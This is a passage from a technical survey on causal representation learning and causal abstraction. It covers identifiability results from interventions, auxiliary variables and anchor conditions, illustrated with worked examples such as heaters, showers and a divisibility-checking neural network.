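A cause can have a strong local effect and still drop out of the large-scale law. In the Ising chain with $K=1$, if one spin is held up and the others settle into equilibrium, its neighbor points up 88 percent of the time, but a spin ten places away does so only 53 percent of the time. The first spin therefore still matters to anyone taking measurements next to it.

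Reutlinger, in *Why Is There Universal Macro-Behavior?*, argues that explanations based on the renormalization group are not causal, because their explanatory force comes from mathematical operations. Other philosophers dispute this. On either view, showing that most microscopic details don't affect the critical exponents is different from showing what would happen if someone changed one of those details.

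Coarse-graining can discard information that matters to people. A magnetic hard disk stores photographs as tiny regions magnetized in one direction or the other. Averaging over larger and larger areas gives a magnetization near zero and erases the photographs along with the other small-scale details, even though the photographs may be all the owner cares about. As with causal states, the photographs would survive only if someone added what the owner values to the quantities being predicted.

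## What must be assumed to recover latent causal variables

Whereas the renormalization group needs a specified distance, causal representation learning assumes that latent variables $Z$ produced the measurements $X$ through an unknown mixing function. For example, the settings of a heater and a lamp might determine every pixel in a photograph of a room. Without further assumptions, infinitely many sets of latent variables could explain the same photographs.

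### Why observation alone is not enough

The simplest case has two latent variables, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, which are independent standard Gaussians. Their joint density is

$$p(z_1,z_2)=\frac{1}{2\pi}\,e^{-(z_1^2+z_2^2)/2}.$$

It depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotating the axes changes nothing. Turning them by 45 degrees gives

$$U=\frac{Z_1+Z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad V=\frac{Z_1-Z_2}{\sqrt2},$$

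which are also independent standard Gaussians. A mixing function that first undoes the rotation will turn $U$ and $V$ into exactly the same data. Statisticians have known this problem for decades as factor rotation, according to a review by Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*.

If the mixing is linear and the latent variables are independent but not Gaussian, they can be recovered up to their order and scale. For example, two independent uniform variables fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, in which a large value of one coordinate forces the other to be near zero, so the new coordinates are not independent. Independent component analysis (ICA) recovers the original variables by finding coordinates that are independent.

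When the mixing is nonlinear, the problem returns for any distribution. The review traces the argument to a construction by Darmois in 1952. Suppose the data are people's heights and weights. For each person, one can compute the percentile of their weight among people of the same height. This percentile is uniformly distributed at every height, so it is independent of height, and the two numbers determine the person's weight. One could also start with weight and compute the percentile of height, or start with body mass index. Each choice gives a pair of independent variables that determines both height and weight.

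Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing function is unrestricted. Restricting the function can reduce this ambiguity. Their conference paper, *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (1998), shows that in two dimensions only a rotation remains ambiguous if the mixing preserves angles and certain other conditions hold. But some restrictions are too strong to be useful. For example, a mixing function that preserves angles and lengths cannot be nonlinear.

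*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) notes that researchers tried to fit the unrestricted model anyway, often by training a network to make its outputs as independent as possible. Even if the outputs were fully independent, they could be height and a weight percentile when the true variables were something else.

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves a version of the impossibility result that applies directly to modern machine learning. For any two or more independent latent variables with a joint density, there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ such that $f(Z)$ has the same distribution as $Z$, yet every component of $f(Z)$ depends on every component of $Z$. It is therefore impossible to determine from $X$ alone whether $Z$ or $f(Z)$ produced it. If a method's output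 matches one of them perfectly, it is completely mixed up with respect to the other.

Locatello and colleagues leave open the possibility of solving the task. The learner needs assumptions that select one solution, and the data must satisfy those assumptions for that solution to be the true one.

### Interventions can pick the axes

Suppose the learner also has data from two other environments (datasets collected under different conditions), and each environment shifts the means of the two Gaussians. The table shows four possible shifts on the original and rotated axes.

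| Shift in $(Z_1,Z_2)$ | Shift in $(U,V)$ | Variables that change one at a time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $(2,0)$ | $(\sqrt2,\sqrt2)$ | $Z_1$ |
| $(0,2)$ | $(\sqrt2,-\sqrt2)$ | $Z_2$ |
| $(\sqrt2,\sqrt2)$ | $(2,0)$ | $U$ |
| $(\sqrt2,-\sqrt2)$ | $(0,2)$ | $V$ |

The rule "each environment changes one variable" selects the original axes if the environments produce the first two shifts, and the rotated axes if they produce the last two.

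For example, let $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ be the flows of hot and cold water in a shower, measured as deviations from their averages. Separate hot and cold taps produce the first pair of shifts, while one control for total flow and another for the balance between hot and cold produce the second. The learner would find "hot" and "cold" in the first shower and "flow" and "balance" in the second, though the water behaves the same way in both.

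Whether an environment changes "one variable at a time" therefore depends on which things are counted as variables. Under this assumption, a theorem can guarantee that the learner will find whatever the environments change separately. The learner will find the variables people care about only if the environments change those variables separately, as the second shower does for a bather who cares about temperature.

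Data can contradict the assumption. If the shifts were $(2,0)$ and $(\sqrt2,\sqrt2)$, they would be at 45 degrees to each other, so no rotation of the axes would make each of them a change in a single variable.

### Five sources of extra information

Interventions are one of several ways to narrow down the answer.

| Route | What the learner has | Main assumption | What it can recover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
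| Auxiliary labels | A label for each observation, such as a country or time period | The latent variables are independent given the label, and their distributions change enough between labels | Each variable, up to order and a function of that variable alone |
| Time series | Observations in order | The latent variables are independent of one another, but each depends on its own past | Each variable, up to order and rescaling |
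| Paired or multiple views | Two or more observations of the same case | Some latent variables keep their values between views | Single variables or blocks, depending on what changes |
| Sparse mechanisms | Data from several conditions | Only a few causal mechanisms differ between conditions | Single variables or blocks, depending on the pattern of changes |
| Interventions | Datasets in which something has acted on the latent variables | The interventions cover every variable and differ enough | The variables and their graph, up to relabeling and rescaling, sometimes with leftover mixing |

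Auxiliary labels work because the mixing function stays the same when the label changes. In the proof that Hyvärinen and colleagues sketch, the log density of latent variable $i$ under label $\tau$ is $b_i(z_i)+\lambda_{\tau,i}q_i(z_i)$, plus a constant. Subtracting the log density of an observation under label 0 gives

$$\log p_\tau(x)-\log p_0(x)=\sum_i(\lambda_{\tau,i}-\lambda_{0,i})\,q_i(z_i)+\text{constant}.$$

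The term for how the mixing function stretches space has canceled. With enough different labels, the learner can solve these equations for the $q_i(z_i)$ up to a linear mixture, which linear ICA can then separate. In the simplest models $q_i(z_i)=z_i^2$, so the result does not show the sign of $z_i$. For example, if $z_i$ were a car's steering angle, the result would not distinguish a left turn from a right turn of the same angle.

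For time series, suppose $Z_1$ has a correlation of 0.9 with its own previous value and $Z_2$ has a correlation of 0.1 with its own. The rotated variables $U$ and $V$ are uncorrelated at the same moment, but the correlation between $U$ now and $V$ one step earlier is $(0.9-0.1)/2=0.4$, which rules out the rotation. If both correlations were 0.9, the difference would be zero and the rotation would go undetected. A 2014 proof, probably the first for general nonlinear mixing, required latent variables with different correlations over time. A 2017 theorem dropped that requirement but needed the variables' dependence on the past to be sufficiently strong and non-Gaussian.

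Paired views give more direct evidence. If a learner could see the same shower before and after someone turned one tap, with everything else unchanged and linear mixing, every difference between paired observations would lie along one of two lines, one for each tap. Such pairs are often unavailable. For example, sequencing a cell's RNA destroys the cell, so nobody can sequence it again after a treatment. The theorems on interventions below therefore use separate samples from each environment.

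The sparse mechanisms principle is to prefer the description with the fewest changes. In the two-tap example, describing the two environments takes two changes in total with the variables "hot" and "cold", but four with "flow" and "balance". This assumption is weaker than requiring that only one variable change at a time, but it depends in the same way on how the environments arose.

The results above on labels and time series also assume that the latent variables do not affect one another, although variables in a causal graph usually do.

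### One intervention per variable

Consider a heater that runs harder in cold weather. Let $W$ be outdoor warmth and $H$ heater output, both measured from their averages, with

$$H=-W+\varepsilon,$$

where $W$ and $\varepsilon$ are independent and have variance 1. Two instruments record $X_1=-2H+2W$ and $X_2=2H-W$. Substituting for $H$ gives

$$X_1=-2\varepsilon+4W,\qquad X_2=2\varepsilon-3W.$$

A second model therefore fits the data perfectly. Its latent variables are $W$ and $\varepsilon$, and neither affects the other. $\varepsilon$ is the part of heater output that the weather does not explain, perhaps because the occupants override the thermostat. The difference between the models matters for the fuel bill, which depends on $H$.

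The equations, though not the heater example, come from *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022), which shows that intervening on $W$ alone can't distinguish the two models. If the weather becomes steadier and the variance of $W$ falls to 1/4, both models still fit. Intervening on $H$ does distinguish them. If someone sets the heater at random, $H$ and $W$ become independent, but $H+W$, which is $\varepsilon$ in the second model, is now correlated with $W$. The second model could then fit only if the intervention had created a new causal link, which the definition of an intervention rules out.

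Squires and colleagues studied linear causal models with linear mixing. They proved that data without interventions, together with data from one perfect intervention on each latent variable, are enough to recover the causal graph, the mixing and the latent variables, up to relabeling and scale. A perfect intervention removes the influence of the variable's usual causes, whereas a soft intervention changes that influence without necessarily removing it. The learner doesn't need to know which variable each intervention targets. In the worst case, one intervention per variable is also necessary. If the variables were directly observed, one fewer in total would be enough.

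The proof uses the inverse of the covariance matrix. If the variables in the heater example are Gaussian, their log density is, apart from constants,

$$-\tfrac12\left[W^2+(H+W)^2\right],$$

with one squared term for each causal mechanism. Steadier weather replaces $W^2$ with $4W^2$, and the difference involves only $W$. Setting the heater at random, with variance 1, replaces $(H+W)^2$ with $H^2$, and the difference involves two separate directions. The algorithm can therefore recognize variables that have no causes, and it works through the graph from there. It needs only covariances, so the method also works for variables that are not Gaussian.

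The assumptions are demanding. Squires and colleagues suggest that the environments might be cells exposed to different small molecules, each of which completely disrupts one mechanism. They do not expect every molecule to be this selective, and propose filtering out those that are not. An intervention on one variable can change the inverse covariance matrix in at most two directions, which allows a partial check from the data. But both showers would pass this check, because each has a set of variables that its controls change one at a time.

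### Unrestricted mixing and pairs of interventions

*Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) allows any smooth, invertible mixing function and any smooth causal mechanisms. Its theorem for an arbitrary number of latent variables requires two different perfect interventions on each variable.

Suppose environments $a$ and $b$ both intervene on variable $i$. For any observation $x$, produced by latent values $z$,

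$$\frac{p^a(x)}{p^b(x)}=\frac{p_i^a(z_i)}{p_i^b(z_i)}.$$

The other mechanisms and the mixing function are the same in both environments, so they cancel in the ratio of the two densities. For example, suppose one experimenter draws heater settings from a normal distribution with mean 0 and another draws them from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The log of the second experiment's density divided by the first's is then $2h-2$, where $h$ is the heater setting. A learner who knew how much more common each photograph was in the second dataset could calculate the heater setting without knowing what a heater looks like.

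In any rival representation that meets the assumptions, this ratio must also depend on only one variable. If the ratio rises everywhere or falls everywhere, that variable must be a function of $h$ alone. *Causal Component Analysis* (Liang, Kekić and colleagues, 2023) gives an example where this condition fails because the densities in all environments are flat and equal inside a small square. Swirling the points around the center of the square mixes the two variables but leaves every dataset unchanged.

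The theorem also assumes that the learner knows the number of latent variables, that every combination of their values is possible, and that causal influences do not cancel out. The learner must know which datasets form a pair, though not which variable the pair targets. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that such pairs could come from running the same experiment twice with different settings. But knowing the pairs is a stronger assumption than it sounds. In *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025) prove that for single-variable interventions, knowing which interventions share a target is equivalent to knowing all the targets, up to relabeling.

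With only two latent variables, data without interventions and one perfect intervention on each variable are enough to recover them, as long as the original and altered mechanisms are not finely tuned to each other. Von Kügelgen and colleagues conjecture that this extends to more variables. Extending the result is difficult because a rival model of $n$ variables can assign the interventions to the wrong variables in $n!-1$ ways, or 119 for five variables.

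Liang and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that the learner knows the causal graph and the intervention targets. One perfect intervention per variable is then enough to recover the variables, however many there are. Recovery generally fails if even one variable that has a cause is not intervened on.

All these results leave the labels and scales of the latent variables undetermined. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that interventional data cannot resolve this ambiguity, because every intervention on the true variables corresponds to an equally simple one on the rescaled variables. The strength of each causal influence, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the same in every equivalent solution, but the numerical result of an intervention is different.

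Anyone who wants to state a goal in terms of the learned variables may need to calibrate them first. A learned "room temperature" might run from 0 to 1, with higher values for colder rooms, so "keep the room between 18 and 24 degrees" has no meaning until someone calibrates the variable. That should be fairly easy, since photographs of the room at 18 and 24 degrees would show which learned values match those temperatures.

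### Blocks and leftover mixing

With weaker interventions, calibration is not enough. Liang and colleagues work out what a learner would recover from the chain $Z_1\to Z_2\to Z_3$ if it were given the graph.

| Interventions | First learned variable depends on | Second depends on | Third depends on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One perfect intervention on each variable | $Z_1$ | $Z_2$ | $Z_3$ |
| One soft intervention on each variable | $Z_1$ | $Z_1,Z_2$ | $Z_1,Z_2,Z_3$ |
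| One perfect intervention on $Z_1$ and three on $Z_2$ and $Z_3$ together | $Z_1$ | $Z_2,Z_3$ | $Z_2,Z_3$ |

In the last row, the learner recovers $Z_2$ and $Z_3$ only as a block.

Jin and Syrgkanis (2023) showed that with enough varied soft interventions, each latent variable remains mixed only with what they call its surrounding parents. Ng and colleagues define $Z_j$ as a surrounding parent of $Z_i$ if it directly causes both $Z_i$ and everything that $Z_i$ directly causes.

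In a room where outdoor temperature affects the heater and both affect room temperature, the learner can recover outdoor temperature up to rescaling, because it has no causes in the graph. Outdoor temperature is a surrounding parent of heater output, so the learned "heater" may be any mixture of the two. Room temperature causes nothing else in the graph, so both of its causes are surrounding parents. The learned "room temperature" could be room temperature plus half of outdoor temperature minus heater output. The learner has the correct graph, but room temperature, the variable that people in the room care about, is mixed with the most other variables.

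Soft interventions cannot remove this mixing because the mechanisms can be redefined to fit the mixed variables. If $R$ is room temperature, $H$ is heater output and $R'=R-H$, then any rule that gives $R$ from outdoor temperature and $H$ can be rewritten to give $R'$ from the same two inputs. A perfect intervention on $R$ would make $R$ independent of $H$, but $R'$ would still depend on $H$.

Ng and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind under more realistic conditions. The mixing can be any smooth invertible function, each environment can change several mechanisms at once, and the learner doesn't need to know which ones. But the latent variables must follow a restricted form, such as each being a nonlinear function of its causes plus Gaussian noise. In that model, the log density is quadratic in any variable that has no effects, so certain third derivatives are zero. This helps identify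 which variables come last in the causal order.

The environments must also differ in many independent ways. For the three variables in the room, the first of the theorem's two conditions requires 10 environments, compared with four in the linear theorem with perfect interventions.

### Fewer environments and finite data

One intervention per latent variable becomes impractical when there are many variables. In *Beyond identifiability*, Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) prove that in the linear case, the number of environments needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of latent variables. This is consistent with the lower bound of Squires and colleagues, which applies when each environment targets a single variable, because Lee and colleagues allow each environment to act on many variables at once.

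The interventions freeze variables at a constant value. For every pair of variables, each must be frozen in some environment where the other is not. With six variables and four environments, each variable can be frozen in a different pair of environments, since there are six ways to choose two environments out of four. The variable frozen in environments 1 and 2 is then the only one that varies in both 3 and 4. Comparing the directions in which the data vary in those two environments reveals how that variable affects the measurements.

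By the same counting, 13 environments are enough for 1,000 variables, because there are 1,716 ways to choose six environments out of 13. The learner also needs data without interventions under two sets of noise levels, and no two variables can have the same ratio between their two levels. It does not need a list of which variables each environment freezes.

Most identifiability theorems assume that the learner knows the exact distribution in each environment. Lee and colleagues also calculate how errors shrink with a finite sample. With $n$ samples, $p$ measured quantities and at most $r$ unfrozen variables in any environment, the typical error in the estimated mixing is at most proportional to

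$$\sqrt{\frac{r\log(pn)}{n}}.$$

Halving the error therefore takes slightly more than four times as much data. The only comparable earlier bound they know of shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving the error would take 16 times as much.

Recovering the causal graph is harder, because a weak causal link can look like noise. The guarantee requires the weakest link among $d$ latent variables to exceed a multiple of $\sqrt{d^2\log(pn)/n}$, where $p$ is the number of measured quantities and $n$ is the number of samples. For 10 latent variables and 1,000 measured quantities, this is about 0.4 with 10,000 samples and 0.05 with a million. The theorem does not give the multiple, so these figures show only how the requirement changes with more data.

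These results bring the linear theory much closer to practical use, but the model has no measurement noise, and an intervention must stop a variable from varying completely, so a drug that reduces a gene's activity by 80 percent would not qualify. "Freezing a subset of the variables" also assumes a particular choice of variables, just as "one variable at a time" does. For example, an environment that freezes the total flow of a shower still lets the hot and cold flows vary.

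### Discrete variables and hidden graphs

The impossibility theorems above concern continuous latent variables and largely unrestricted mixing. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (Zhang, Wang and Gu, 2026) instead assumes discrete latent variables and restricts the mixing, and it obtains a recovery guarantee from observational data alone. Its main example is educational testing, where each latent variable records whether a student has mastered a skill, and each question depends on only some of the skills. Given which skills a student has mastered, the answers to different questions are independent.

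Under further conditions, the data determine how common each combination of skills is and which questions depend on which skills, up to relabeling the skills and apart from exceptions with zero volume. Observational data still cannot determine the direction of every causal arrow, so the estimation procedure recovers the graph among the skills only up to the usual equivalence class.

Zhang and colleagues argue that discrete variables are easier to interpret because they have no arbitrary scale. A learned continuous "ability" would need a cutoff for mastery, which would depend on that scale. Using discrete variables is an advantage when the underlying variable really is discrete, but if mastery comes in degrees, treating it as all or nothing builds in a cutoff from the start.

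Sometimes the graph is recoverable even when the latent variables are not. *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions* (Jiang and Aragam, 2023) allows noisy measurements, arbitrary nonlinear relationships and an unknown number of latent variables. The method uses the dependencies between measurements and how they change after at most one perfect intervention on each latent variable.

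The direction of some arrows remains ambiguous. Suppose two variables are correlated, and an intervention on one of them makes them independent. The intervention must have acted on the effect, since acting on the cause would have left them correlated. But if the learner doesn't know which variable the intervention acted on, either one could be the effect. Jiang and Aragam's conditions also require that unrelated latent variables have at least some unrelated measurements. That is plausible for a questionnaire but fails if every latent variable affects every pixel.

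### When the assumptions are wrong

A learner that assumes the wrong causal structure may also recover the wrong latent variables. Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested this on 50 simulated systems, each with two latent variables and two measured ones. They fitted one model with the correct graph and intervention targets, and others with the wrong graph or targets. The correct model usually fit new data best, and was the only one to approximately recover the latent variables.

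Liang and colleagues found that a model with no causal links between the latent variables recovered them less accurately than one with the correct causal graph. The gap widened as the true links became stronger.

These experiments suggest that fit can help choose between competing structures, at least in small systems. But each experiment included the correct structure among the candidates. With real data, all the candidates may be wrong, and the number of possible graphs grows so fast that von Kügelgen and colleagues consider searching them impractical even for a moderate number of variables.

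Hidden confounders are a further difficulty. In principle, a learner can always treat them as additional latent variables. But almost all the theorems for nonlinear mixing require the measurements to determine the value of every latent variable, which becomes less likely as more variables are added. For example, a camera in the living room may capture everything that matters about the lamp but reveal nothing about the basement fuse box that controls both the lamp and the heater.

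## Proofs about learning a coarser causal model directly

Recovering every latent variable is often unnecessary. If every available intervention changes two latent variables together, a learner may be unable to separate them but still able to learn a correct model that treats the pair as one variable. Causal abstraction looks for this kind of smaller causal model, whose predictions about interventions agree with those of a detailed one.

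In causal representation learning, hidden variables also produce the measurements, whereas in causal abstraction the measured quantities affect one another, as neurons do, and each coarse variable is a function of them.

### Two routes to the same prediction

*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* introduced a widely used definition, the exact transformation. It has two parts. The state map $\tau$ takes each microstate to the values of the coarse variables. The intervention map $\omega$ takes each permitted intervention $i$ on the detailed model $L$ to an intervention $\omega(i)$ on the coarse model $H$. The coarse model is an exact transformation of the detailed one if, for every permitted $i$,

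$$\tau\big(P_L^{\,i}\big)=P_H^{\,\omega(i)}.$$

The left side is the distribution of coarse values that results from intervening in the detailed model and then summarizing. The right side is the distribution that results from translating the intervention and then applying it to the coarse model. Mathematicians draw these two routes as the sides of a square diagram, which commutes when both routes lead to the same distribution. If it commutes, one can predict a heater's effect on the temperature of a room by adding heat to a model that contains only temperature, instead of simulating every air molecule and then calculating the temperature.

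The definition also requires $\omega$ to preserve order. If one intervention makes all the changes that another does, plus some more, the same must be true of their translations.

When the routes disagree, the gap between them measures the error. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2026) uses the largest gap over all choices of coarse causes and effects. It also lets several detailed models each describe part of one coarse model. For example, a study of hunting and a study of wolves and eagles could both fit into a general model of deer and squirrels.

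Total cholesterol fails the test because two interventions can produce the same total but have opposite effects, and the coarse model makes the same prediction for both. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, say that most existing definitions of causal abstraction are not well defined in such cases. Many closely related definitions exist, and Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, see no consensus on which one suits which situation.

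### A chain with two factors

Most uses of causal abstraction start with an expert's guess at the coarse model and then test it. Saulus and colleagues instead try to learn the coarse model from low-level measurements alone. They assume that the measured variables influence one another only through a small number of factors, as in this chain:

$$X_1,X_2\;\to\; Z_1\;\to\; X_3,X_4\;\to\; Z_2\;\to\; X_5,X_6.$$

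Leaving out the factors gives a detailed graph with eight arrows, four from the first pair of variables to the second and four from the second pair to the third. Leaving out the measured variables gives a coarse graph with one arrow, $Z_1\to Z_2$. A graph is "low-rank" if fewer factors than measured variables are enough to reproduce its arrows exactly. This chain needs two factors for six variables.

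Suppose that $Z_1=X_1+X_2$, $X_3=Z_1+U_3$, $X_4=2Z_1+U_4$ and $Z_2=X_3+X_4$, where $U_3$ and $U_4$ are noise. Substituting gives the coarse equation

$$Z_2=3Z_1+U_3+U_4.$$

If $X_1=1$, $X_2=2$ and both noise terms are zero, then $Z_1=3$, $X_3=3$, $X_4=6$ and $Z_2=9$. Forcing $X_3$ to 10 in the detailed model leaves $X_4$ at 6, so $Z_2$ becomes 16. In the coarse model, the same intervention changes the equation for $Z_2$ to $10+2Z_1+U_4$, which also gives 16.

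The translated intervention does not fix $Z_2$, which still responds to $Z_1$ through $X_4$. Fixing $Z_2$ would require setting both $X_3$ and $X_4$. Forcing $X_5$ affects neither factor, so it translates to no intervention. If $X_5$ were a patient's pain, the coarse model would include its cause $Z_2$ but not the pain itself, and a painkiller that acted directly on $X_5$ would appear to do nothing.

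Saulus and colleagues prove that the factors always form a causal abstraction of the measured variables. The proof follows the graph from its start. Both ways of computing the factors calculate $Z_1$ from the same $X_1$ and $X_2$, so they agree on $Z_1$. They then use the same equations, noise and forced values to get $X_3$ and $X_4$, so they also agree on $Z_2$. This holds for every setting of the noise, and therefore for every noise distribution. If an exact transformation worked for only one distribution, the two models' mechanisms could still differ.

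The theorem is less surprising than it may sound, because the coarse model reuses the detailed model's equations and noise. It would hold even if every measured variable had its own factor, in which case the coarse model would be no simpler than the detailed one. The important assumption is that a few factors are enough, which Saulus and colleagues find plausible for genes and neurons because many of these perform similar functions. They also assume that the factors have no noise of their own.

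### The anchor condition

The learner must first find the arrows between the measured variables. Lopez and colleagues (2022) showed that the data determine all these arrows if at least two variables feed each factor, there are no hidden confounders and causal influences do not cancel out. In the chain, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, but when $X_3$ is known, a higher $X_1$ suggests a lower $X_2$. This pattern shows that both arrows point toward $X_3$.

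The arrows alone do not determine the factors. For example, splitting $Z_1$ into two factors, one feeding $X_3$ and the other $X_4$, would not change the behavior of any measured variable. Saulus and colleagues rule this out with the anchor condition, which requires each factor to have an in-anchor and an out-anchor. An in-anchor is a measured variable that feeds that factor and no other, and an out-anchor is a measured variable that depends directly on that factor and no other. In the split version, $X_1$ and $X_2$ each feed both halves of $Z_1$, so neither half has an in-anchor.

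To see how anchors reveal the factors, suppose that $X_2$ also feeds $Z_2$ directly.

| Variable | Factors it feeds | Measured variables it affects directly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $X_1$ | $Z_1$ | $X_3, X_4$ |
| $X_2$ | $Z_1, Z_2$ | $X_3, X_4, X_5, X_6$ |
| $X_3$ | $Z_2$ | $X_5, X_6$ |
| $X_4$ | $Z_2$ | $X_5, X_6$ |

The learner is given only the last column. A variable that feeds two factors affects everything that either factor affects, so its list contains the shorter list of an in-anchor. The in-anchors are therefore the variables whose lists contain no shorter list, here $X_1$, $X_3$ and $X_4$. Each in-anchor's list gives the effects of its factor. Comparing lists of causes in the same way identifies the out-anchors and the variables that feed each factor. This determines the factors and their connections up to relabeling, and the anchors need not be known in advance.

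Many other methods require a constructive abstraction, in which each measured variable belongs to at most one coarse variable. $X_2$ belongs to more than one, which the anchor condition allows. But some graphs violate the condition. For example, if each of three genes affects a different pair of three other genes, no set of three factors has the required anchors.

Finding the connections does not determine the factors' values, because a learner could record $Z_1$ as $(X_1+X_2)^3$ and adjust the later equations to compensate. If each factor must be a weighted sum of the variables that feed into it, only its scale and zero point remain arbitrary.

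### Simulations and an arithmetic network

Saulus and colleagues tested their algorithm on simulated systems with 16, 64 or 128 measured variables and 3, 6 or 8 factors, all built to satisfy the anchor condition. They trained dozens of models on each graph and kept the one that best fit held-out data. Across 13 settings where the equations into or out of the factors were linear, the average correlation between learned and true factors was 0.83.

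As a baseline for that score, the researchers also scored factors that they had mixed with random rotations in six of the settings. The mixed factors still scored between 0.58 and 0.70, compared with 0.73 to 0.93 for the learned ones. The method therefore recovers individual factors, but its advantage was small in the worst setting. When all the equations were nonlinear, the average correlation fell to about 0.63. A measure that allows for nonlinear rescaling gave 0.70 with 16 variables and 0.79 with 64. In one linear setting, training without interventions worked about as well as training with them.

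The algorithm received the true number of factors. Saulus and colleagues do not yet know how it behaves when that number is wrong.

They also trained five small neural networks, each with 96 hidden neurons, to decide whether a number below one million is divisible by 6. The algorithm learned from ordinary runs and from runs in which the researchers replaced one neuron's activity with its value on another input. A person would probably check whether the last digit is even and the digits sum to a multiple of 3. The table shows how well the best-matching factor tracked each concept, averaged over the five networks.

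| Concept | Correlation | Nonlinear dependence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Divisible by 2 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Divisible by 6 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Divisible by 3 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Sum of digits | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Divisible by 5 (a control) | 0.06 | 0.14 |

The evidence for divisibility by 2 is strong. The evidence for divisibility by 6 is weaker than it looks, because a factor that tracked only whether a number was even would have a correlation of 0.45 with divisibility by 6. There is some evidence for divisibility by 3, but the sum of the digits did hardly better than the control. That result is hard to judge, because the network may use a different method from the one people learn at school. The most direct test would be to change the factors and see whether the network's answers change as predicted, but Saulus and colleagues leave this for future work.

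### What other methods need

Several methods learn the map between a detailed model and a coarse one but need data or distributions from both levels. Zhu and colleagues (2024) propose a method that does not need the coarse variables in advance. According to Saulus and colleagues, this method assumes linear causal models, linear maps between levels and interventions that shift variables. It also allows each measured variable to belong to only one factor. Targeted reduction, by contrast, needs a chosen target.

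In *Neural Causal Abstractions*, Xia and Bareinboim (2024) start from groupings that a person has chosen. An economist might combine consumer spending, investment, government spending, imports and exports into gross domestic product, then estimate its effect on average income. The groupings can also merge values. A nutritionist might replace grams of carbohydrate $C$, fat $F$ and protein $P$ with calories, $4C+9F+4P$. Nine grams of carbohydrate and four grams of fat then count as the same intervention, since both provide 36 calories. If the two affect body weight differently, calories have the same problem as total cholesterol. Later in the paper, Xia and Bareinboim learn the representations instead, but the user must still supply causal assumptions.

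*Structural Causal Bottleneck Models* (Bing, Wahl and Runge, 2026) assumes that the causal graph is known but each variable in it may contain many measurements. For example, rainfall in West Africa may depend on temperatures across the Pacific only through whether there is an El Niño or a La Niña. This summary of the temperatures is the bottleneck. If the noise is additive and the bottleneck keeps only the information that the affected variable depends on, observational data determine the bottleneck up to an invertible function. No experiments are needed because the graph already shows what causes what and the model excludes hidden confounders.

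In one of their simulations, a pair of numbers affects two other variables. The first depends on the pair's distance from zero and the second on the numbers' signs. The algorithm correctly divided the plane into rings for the first and quadrants for the second, so the choice of effect still determines the high-level variable. In another test, the true bottleneck had 10 dimensions. A learned bottleneck with fewer dimensions lost information, but one with more did not lower the recovery score. However, the uniqueness proof does not cover oversized bottlenecks, which can keep details that make no difference to the effect.

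DeepCFL does not require interventions. *Learning Macro Variables with Auto-Encoders* (Sridhar et al., 2023) defines a macro-variable as a variable that is simpler than its micro-variable, shares information with it, and has a simple relation to other macro-variables. The method compresses each of two sets of measurements into a summary, and favors summaries where a simple function predicts one from the other. It recovered the known variables in synthetic tasks with high fidelity. But a barometer reading also has a simple relation to a later storm without causing it, so this definition alone cannot separate causes from predictors.

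The system for predicting ultrasound video built by Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) groups image features partly by their predicted responses to movements and rotations. It beat the best competing method by 49 percent on one measure of perceptual error when predicting four steps ahead. Fu and colleagues say that using actions to group features does not guarantee identifiability, and that consistent predictions do not imply strict consistency under intervention. The result is therefore evidence that the variables are useful for prediction, but it does not prove that they are the right causal ones.

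| Method | What someone has to supply |
| --- | --- |
| Saulus and colleagues | The number of factors |
| Zhu and colleagues | Linear models and maps, and shift interventions |
| Xia and Bareinboim (2024) | Causal assumptions about the coarse variables and, in the basic version, the groupings |
| Bing and colleagues | The causal graph and a size for each bottleneck |
| Sridhar and colleagues | Two sets of measurements and a class of simple relations |
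| Fu and colleagues | Records of actions, a trained image encoder and the number of groups |

### How many abstractions can be valid?

Every system has at least two valid abstractions, the detailed model itself and a model with a single variable that never changes. The chain has several more in between, including a model of $Z_1$ alone and a model of $Z_2$ alone. The anchor theorem selects the pair $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ only because it requires the factors to reproduce every arrow in the detailed graph.

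Changing the coordinates also produces exact transformations. Two switches that can each be on or off have four joint states, which can be recoded in 24 ways. Every recoding gives an exact transformation as long as the interventions are recoded too. In one recoding that Zaghw and colleagues consider, the first new variable indicates whether the switches differ and the second gives the position of switch 2. "Turn switch 1 off" then becomes "make the first variable equal to the second", which no longer sets a variable to a fixed value. By their theorem, only eight of the 24 recodings preserve every abstraction that gives each concept its own switch or group of switches. These eight only swap the switches or reverse the meanings of on and off.

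A coarse model's validity also depends on the range of inputs. *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* constructs a coarse model that passes the formal test when two binary inputs always agree, even though it misdescribes the underlying computation. Once the inputs can differ, the model makes a wrong prediction.

A system with many independent parts has an enormous number of valid abstractions. In the earlier example of 100 pixels that each control a lamp, a model of any subset of the pixels and their lamps agrees with the full model under every intervention. That gives $2^{100}$ valid abstractions, even without merging or recoding. Someone who reads by one of the lamps needs a model that includes it, but models that leave it out are equally valid.

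## When a scene can be divided into objects in only one way

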